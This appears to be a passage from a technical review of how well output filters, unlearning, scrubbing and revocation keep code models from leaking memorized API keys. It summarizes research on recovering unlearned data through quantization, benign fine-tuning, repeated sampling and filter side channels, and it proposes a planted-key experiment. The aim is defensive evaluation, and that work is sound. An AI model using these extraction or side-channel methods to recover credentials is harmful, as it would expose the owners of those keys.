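For accidental leaks from a hosted model, the output filter probably ranks first, because the operator can switch it on at once and it covers keys that nobody has reported. It ranks below scrubbing and revocation when someone is extracting keys deliberately, and it offers no protection when people can download the weights. Revocation works in all four situations because it doesn't depend on the model. Unlearning is the hardest to rank.

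### Filters and altered text

A filter that looks for exact copies misses text that the model has changed slightly. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that stopped models from copying any short sequence on a list taken from the training data. The models still produced close variants of memorized passages. Counting near copies as well as exact ones doubled the measured amount of memorized text in the worst case, though the researchers warn that their similarity measure can overcount or undercount near copies. They conclude that such filters are necessary but not sufficient.

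The study used models that are now old, and it tested prose and ordinary code rather than keys. A near copy of a paragraph can be as harmful as the original, but a key with one wrong character is useless, so the result matters for keys only when someone can recover the exact string from the altered version. Later evidence on keys is no more reassuring, since Huang and colleagues still obtained an estimated 70 memorized secrets from Copilot with its public-code filter on.

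### Forgotten text after compression

Unlearning changes the weights, so it should protect a downloaded model too. But people often alter a downloaded model. Many compress it by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Companies also quantize models, and *DurableUn* (2026) describes four or eight bits per weight as usual in production.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six unlearning methods on MUSE, a benchmark that includes BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Methods that also protected the model's other abilities left it with 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, but compressing the model to four bits raised this to 83%. Compressing it to eight bits made little difference.

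The table gives some verbatim recall scores, which measure how much the model's continuation of a passage overlaps with the true text.

| Model | News, full precision | News, 4 bits | Books, full precision | Books, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 14.1 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 0.3 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 66.0 |
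| Retrained without the text | 20.8 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |

After compression to four bits, the two unlearned models recalled almost as much of the news articles as the compressed original did. The model unlearned by gradient ascent without any protection for other abilities still scored zero, but it also scored zero on questions about material it was supposed to retain. The retrained model scored above zero because its output shares common words with the true text, and its score did not rise after compression.

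Zhang and colleagues explain the failure with an example in which the largest weight is 200. Four-bit compression rounds every weight to a multiple of 25, so a weight of 30 and the 33 it might become after unlearning both round to 25, and the change is lost. With eight bits, the multiples are 1.5625 apart, so the two weights become about 29.7 and 32.8 and the change largely survives. Real weights are much smaller, but the proportions work the same way. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation.

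Unlearning methods tend to make small changes to a model's weights because large ones damage the model. According to Zhang and colleagues, common benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while ordinary training often uses rates ten to thirty times as high. Chu and colleagues used 0.000003 for CodeEraser and found that setting the rate too high hurt programming scores. CodeEraser's changes may therefore be small enough to be undone by rounding the weights to four bits, but Chu and colleagues did not test this.

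Zhang and colleagues' remedy raises the learning rate and updates only the parts of the model most relevant to the text to be unlearned. On the novels, it kept the NPO model's verbatim recall at zero after compression, versus 66.0 without it. The compressed model's score on retained material fell from 53.2 to 43.2. Combined with another method, the remedy cut the score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2 before any compression.

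Newer methods hold up better after compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports verbatim recall of 5.79 on the news articles and 0.87 on the novels after four-bit compression, although the model's score on questions about the news articles rose by 9.43 points to 28.80. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) traces the problem to directions in which a tiny change to the weights undoes the forgetting. Its method avoids those directions and, on the same benchmark, forgets more durably at a comparable level of usefulness. These results show that failure after compression isn't inevitable, but they come from the methods' developers.

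### Fine-tuning that restores what a model forgot

Fine-tuning can also undo unlearning, even when the new data doesn't contain the forgotten text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a version of Llama-2-7b-chat forget ten of the 200 invented authors in a benchmark called TOFU. They then fine-tuned it either on questions about other details of the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces, or on questions about the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions.

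Fine-tuning on similarly worded questions restored far more of the forgotten names than fine-tuning on the authors' other details. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the other details brought back no names, while the similar questions brought names back after a few updates. With another unlearning method, SCRUB, the names returned completely.

The researchers found that unlearning had mostly suppressed the repeated phrasing, such as "The full name of the author is", and the names themselves less. Once new examples restored the phrasing, the model produced the names again.

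Configuration files have even more uniform phrasing. Yoon and colleagues measure the similarity of two strings as

1 − d / max(length₁, length₂),

where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one string into the other. Their similarly worded questions scored 0.45 on average. Take two lines that assign different Fernmap keys to `maps_key`. Each has 34 characters and only the 16 random ones can differ, so the similarity is at least 1 − 16/34, or 0.53. If the finding carries over to code, a company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own configuration files could bring back other people's keys by accident.

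CodeEraser may be less vulnerable to this problem than plain gradient ascent, because it preserves the code around the key and so leaves less suppressed text for later examples to restore.

An earlier benchmark, *BLUR* (2025), found that fine-tuning restores forgotten material best when the fine-tuning data covers a similar subject. Yoon and colleagues dispute this because the datasets differed in size, so the models received different amounts of training. When they equalized the amount of training, even meaningless filler text restored about as much Harry Potter knowledge as descriptions of the characters did. Both studies found that harmless data can reverse unlearning.

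As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues propose rewriting the forget set in many different forms before unlearning. With this change, no names returned after 50 unlearning steps, and the model kept more of its other knowledge. The equivalent for a key would be to place it in several different pieces of code and unlearn it in each.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports stronger results with a method called JensUn. After fine-tuning on unrelated data, the model answered 3% of the forgotten questions correctly, compared with 23% for the closest competitor. In a harsher test, the researchers retrained the model on two of the five forgotten topics, and accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a component that lowered recovery after fine-tuning even when the compared models had forgotten equally well beforehand.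 These are improvements, but a 15% recovery rate would still be too high for live passwords.

### Repeated sampling and new contexts

Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token. Deployed models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a suppressed answer can reappear if someone asks often enough. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured this on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table shows the share of forgotten questions for which at least one of several answers revealed the information when the model sampled from its full range of tokens.

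| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| Retrained without the data | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| Unlearned with RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained model never saw the answers, so its 62.2% must come from guessing. An author's field or birthplace has a limited number of likely values. Much of NPO's apparent leakage is therefore guesswork too, and the difference between the two models better measures what the NPO model retained after unlearning.

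RULE, the researchers' own method, samples many answers during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. It worked less well on the MUSE news articles, where its leakage score reached 0.50 after 16 answers, compared with 0.77 for NPO.

Nobody can guess a Fernmap key, so for keys the retrained model would score practically zero and any leak would count. Suppose unlearning leaves the whole key with a probability of 1% per attempt. A greedy test would probably report success. The chance that the key appears at least once in 128 attempts is

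1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.72.

Chu and colleagues used greedy decoding, so their results can't rule out a remaining leakage probability of this size. An operator can reduce the risk by restricting sampling to the most likely tokens. On TOFU, this kept leakage nearly constant no matter how many answers the researchers drew. An operator can't enforce this restriction on someone running downloaded weights, who chooses their own sampling settings.

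Changing the context can have a similar effect. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier studies in which unlearned models still gave forgotten information when asked rephrased or translated questions. Chu and colleagues tested each secret only in its original file, but Huang and colleagues found about half of their matches in other contexts, so a key could pass CodeEraser's test and still appear in a different program.

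None of these durability tests used code or credentials, so the conclusion that unlearned keys might be recoverable is inferred from tests on news, novels, invented biographies and exam questions. That could overstate the risk, since unlearning is counted as a failure for prose if most of a paragraph can be recovered, while recovering most of a key is harmless. The risk could also be understated, because the owner of a live key can't tolerate even a rare successful extraction.

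### What the defences themselves reveal

A filter's refusal can reveal that a key was real. This happens if the filter blocks only listed keys from the training data, to avoid false alarms. If it instead blocks every string in Fernmap's format, it refuses real and invented keys alike, so a refusal shows only that the string looks like a key.

A Fernmap key is too long to guess, but a filter that confirms guesses could still expose it. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that filters that block training text can expose private keys from the training data, even keys the model had not memorized. Blocking by format is therefore safer for keys. An operator usually needs a list to block passwords, and a refusal could confirm a lucky guess.

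Unlearning can leave a similar trace if it makes a string less likely than one the model never saw. Zhang and colleagues score how well a test can distinguish forgotten news articles from unseen ones, with a model retrained without them scoring zero. The original model scored −99.8. After unlearning with NPO and retain-set training, the score was 107.2, so the articles stood out about as much as before, but in the opposite direction. After four-bit compression, the score returned to −99.8. This trace could help someone choose between guesses at a password, but for a random key it helps only someone who already has the key and wants to know whether the model trained on it.

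The files used to build a defence are also a risk. To unlearn a key, a developer needs the key itself, usually with the code around it. Chu and colleagues' dataset holds 50,000 samples and records where every sensitive string is and how well a model had memorized it. Rewriting a forget set in many forms, as Yoon and colleagues suggest, adds more copies. Anyone who steals such a file can read the secrets without extracting them from the model. Removal logs from a scrubbing pipeline carry the same risk if they contain the secrets in full.

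A hashed list, like the one suggested earlier for output filters, partly solves this problem because the operator doesn't have to store the keys themselves. Ippolito and colleagues used a compact variant, a Bloom filter, which never misses a listed string but occasionally flags one that isn't listed. Their filter needed 1.6 gigabytes to cover the repeated ten-token sequences in 800 gigabytes of text. A filter for keys would be smaller. By the standard formula, 100 million keys need about 360 megabytes with a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

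Hashing protects long random keys well but weak passwords badly. Someone who stole the list of hashes and tested a trillion strings per second would need about 250,000 years to try every possible Fernmap key. But if `rover-fern` consists of two words from a list of 5,000, they would have only 25 million combinations to try. The operator can make guessing much harder by mixing a separately stored secret value into every hash, but must then protect that value.

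Hashing has two further limits. An attacker can still learn whether a string is on the list by seeing whether the filter blocks it. And a hashed list can't serve as a forget set, because gradient ascent needs the actual tokens. The developer can delete the forget set after unlearning and keep hashes to check later output. Having the issuer revoke each key before it goes into the file is safer still, because a thief would then get only keys that no longer work.

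### Suppression or removal

Much of this disagreement is about whether unlearning removes a key from the weights or only suppresses it in the output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) examined this by training a small decoder for each layer of several unlearned models to read that layer's internal state, then testing the decoders on forgotten material held out of their training. Across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP (a benchmark of hazardous knowledge), it found that current methods mostly leave the content in the internal states and make the model's output insensitive to it.

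Suppression may be enough for the operator of a hosted model, but it is much less useful for downloadable weights, because the operator no longer controls what other people do with the model.

Deliberate extraction can't recover the keys that scrubbing catches, because the model never trains on them. Similarly, compressing the retrained models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment didn't increase their recall, because there was nothing to bring back. But nothing in the weights protects the keys that scrubbing misses, which would be about one in five with BigCode's detector. Debenedetti and colleagues found that deduplicating the data before differentially private training can void the formal privacy guarantee, because one person's file can then determine whether someone else's stays in the data.

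A second experiment with planted keys could show whether unlearning removes credentials from code models. Researchers would train a code model on a corpus containing 200 invented Fernmap keys, each in ten configuration files, and confirm that the model can reproduce them. They would then unlearn 100 keys and leave the other 100 untouched. They would also train a second model on the same corpus with all 200 keys scrubbed.

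They would then count the complete keys that each model produces in five conditions:

- directly after unlearning
- after compression to eight and to four bits
- after fine-tuning on ordinary code without any keys
- after fine-tuning on configuration files with the same layout but different keys
- after fine-tuning followed by compression to four bits

In each condition, the researchers would test every key in its original file and in new code, using both greedy decoding and 128 random samples. Fine-tuning results depend on the learning rate, so they should try several rates and report the worst outcome, as *Erase or Hide?* (2025) does. The 100 untouched keys are necessary because compression alone weakens memory, as it did in the original model that Zhang and colleagues tested. If an unlearned key stays hidden after compression, the researchers need to know whether an untouched key would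 have survived.

If the unlearned keys were as hard to extract as they are from the scrubbed model in every condition, unlearning would be worth using alongside scrubbing for reported keys. If they could be extracted again after four-bit compression or routine fine-tuning, developers should treat unlearning as a temporary measure for hosted models and remove the keys from the data before training the next model.
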